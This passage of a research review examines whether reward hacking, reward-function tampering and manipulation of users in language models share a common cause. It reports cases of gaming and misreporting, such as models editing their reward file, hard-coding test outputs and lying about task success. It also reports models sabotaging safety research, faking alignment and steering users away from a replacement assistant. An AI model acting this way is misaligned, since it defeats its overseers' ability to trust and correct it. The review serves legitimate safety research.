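*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was the first experiment to suggest a link between the failures. The researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, starting with flattery. They then gave the models access to a file containing their own reward function. Some models rewrote it, although no earlier task had trained them to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the rate was under 1% and that neither retraining the models on tasks without gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

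This is reward-function tampering, although, as *Alignment Tampering* points out, the edited file played no part in the actual training. The models started from flattery, which is weaker than manipulation because it tells people what they already want to hear rather than changing what they want. They also practised several kinds of gaming along the way, so flattery alone may not have been enough to lead to tampering. The result is stronger evidence for a shared tendency to game evaluators than for a link between tampering and steering people's goals.

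In a follow-up, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), models learned to hack from feedback in their prompts, without further training. The tasks again included flattery, but the prompt told the model that a learned preference model scored its answers and that its private reasoning was hidden from the scorer. This directed the model's attention to the evaluator from the start, so the experiment is a poor test of whether a model would develop that focus on its own.

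### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published a larger study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained models on coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training process, that the models could pass by cheating. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, though training had rewarded none of this. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but it doesn't develop the wider misconduct.

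Two attempts to repeat the study with openly available models had different outcomes. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, with a control group trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. One exploit changed how the testing program reported its results, which counts as tampering. Most models learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. The four runs that produced the most serious published examples had average misalignment rates between 4.0% and 6.4%. One run reached 65% on a single test, in which the model can frame a colleague for a violation. Inoculation prompting gave no measurable benefit.

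Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs or ending the program before the tests ran. They too compared it with models trained on a version without loopholes. Cheating models scored worse on an average of ten misalignment measures, while models with inoculation prompts scored about as well as those that never cheated.

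Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find bugs. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

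That association is the best evidence for a shared disposition, because the same cheating leads to different conduct depending on what the model takes the cheating to mean. The disposition seems to be more about the kind of agent the model is acting as than about a plan to control its reward. It is unknown whether the disposition extends to changing what users want, because none of the ten measures tests for that. One covers deceiving a user unprompted, and another gives the model a chance to blackmail people to stop a monitoring system.

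Other studies support the narrower claim that reinforcement learning spreads gaming from one task to another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since the earlier models often couldn't complete the more complicated tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found much more gaming in a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning than in its sibling. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking learned in a small puzzle environment spreads to unfamiliar domains.

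In one non-coding task from the comparison of reasoning models, an email assistant reads a colleague's message recommending a better assistant and can advise the user to ignore it. The test measures how much more often it does this than when the message recommends replacing a different product. An assistant that hides the message influences its user's choices by withholding information, but the test doesn't show whether the same model would also edit its score.

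Among the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. This ranking doesn't show whether the models that game most are also the most likely to tamper or to manipulate people.

### Whether one treatment works on both

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the same method against cheating and flattery. They trained a model on programs that pass only the visible test, while instructing it to write such programs. When later tested without this instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same programs without the instruction. They trained another model on conversations in which it praises a user who has correctly solved a maths problem. Such training normally teaches a model to agree with wrong answers too. Telling the model during training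 that the user was correct reduced this effect.

The method therefore works on both behaviours, but each needed its own instruction. Even changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. If one disposition caused all flattery, the instructions that reduced praise should also have reduced false agreement somewhat. The experiments trained small models on examples instead of using reinforcement learning, so the separation may not hold for larger systems. Wichers and colleagues also did not check whether inoculating a model against cheating reduces flattery, or whether inoculating it against flattery reduces cheating.

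In Jose and Stastny's work, inoculation separates the failures in another way. It leaves the cheating in place but removes the misconduct that would otherwise follow, so the link between them can be broken. This doesn't show that they had separate causes to begin with, because inoculation may work by blocking a route that connected the two behaviours.

General safety training has worked poorly against both failures. It didn't eliminate reward-file editing in Denison and colleagues' experiment. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into their training, up to 75% of the data, and harmful behaviour fell only slightly while scores on safety tests improved. When they used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to discourage users from booking. The resistance of both failures to these methods is weak evidence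 of a common cause, since a weak method can fail against unrelated problems.

Remedies that cut a causal path are easier to apply when the path runs through a machine than when it runs through a person, because an assistant has to talk to its user. Africa and Ting largely removed grade inflation on two of their three tasks by ignoring the model's grades. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which deliberately gives a model write access to its tests to study hacking, acknowledges that restricting the model's permissions is generally simpler in practice.

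### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model on one failure and then tests it for the other in the sense that matters here. The table shows how close each comes:

| Study | What training rewarded | What the researchers then tested | Changes to what a user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Ting | High self-grades | Grades and accuracy | Not tested |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' approval | Deception, harmful advice, flattery | Not tested directly |
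| Denison and colleagues | Flattery and other gaming | Editing a reward file | Not tested |
| Jose and Stastny | Cheating on coding tests | Ten measures of misconduct | Not tested |

The missing experiment would train some copies of a model on tasks where they can raise their reward by editing the scoring program, and other copies to serve simulated users whose wishes they can shift towards whatever is easiest to deliver. Control copies would train on the same tasks with the scoring program locked, or with users whose wishes stay fixed. The researchers would then give every copy the chance both to edit a scoring program and to shift users' wishes. Finally, they would train copies on both failures together and inoculate them against only one.

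The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Shared disposition | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Copies trained to edit the score, given changeable users | Manipulate more than the controls | Same as the controls |
| Copies trained to shift users' wishes, given an unlocked scoring program | Edit more than the controls | Same as the controls |
| Copies trained on both, inoculated against editing | Both failures decrease | Only editing decreases |

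Another group should learn ordinary cheating, such as hard-coding expected outputs, without touching the scoring program. If this group manipulated users as much as the score editors did, manipulation would be linked to cheating in general rather than to tampering in particular.

Manipulation is harder to measure than reward tampering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a language model to look for manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found them in 30.3% of responses when the researchers explicitly steered the model being tested towards manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. But these cues are an unreliable sign that a user's wishes have changed, because they can have no effect and wishes can change without them. An experiment would also have to record what users want before and after the conversation, and compare any changes with those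 in users who talked to the original model. Simulated users make this affordable, though they may change their minds more easily, or for different reasons, than people do. Williams and colleagues avoided real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, and an experiment designed to change what people want would face the same objections.
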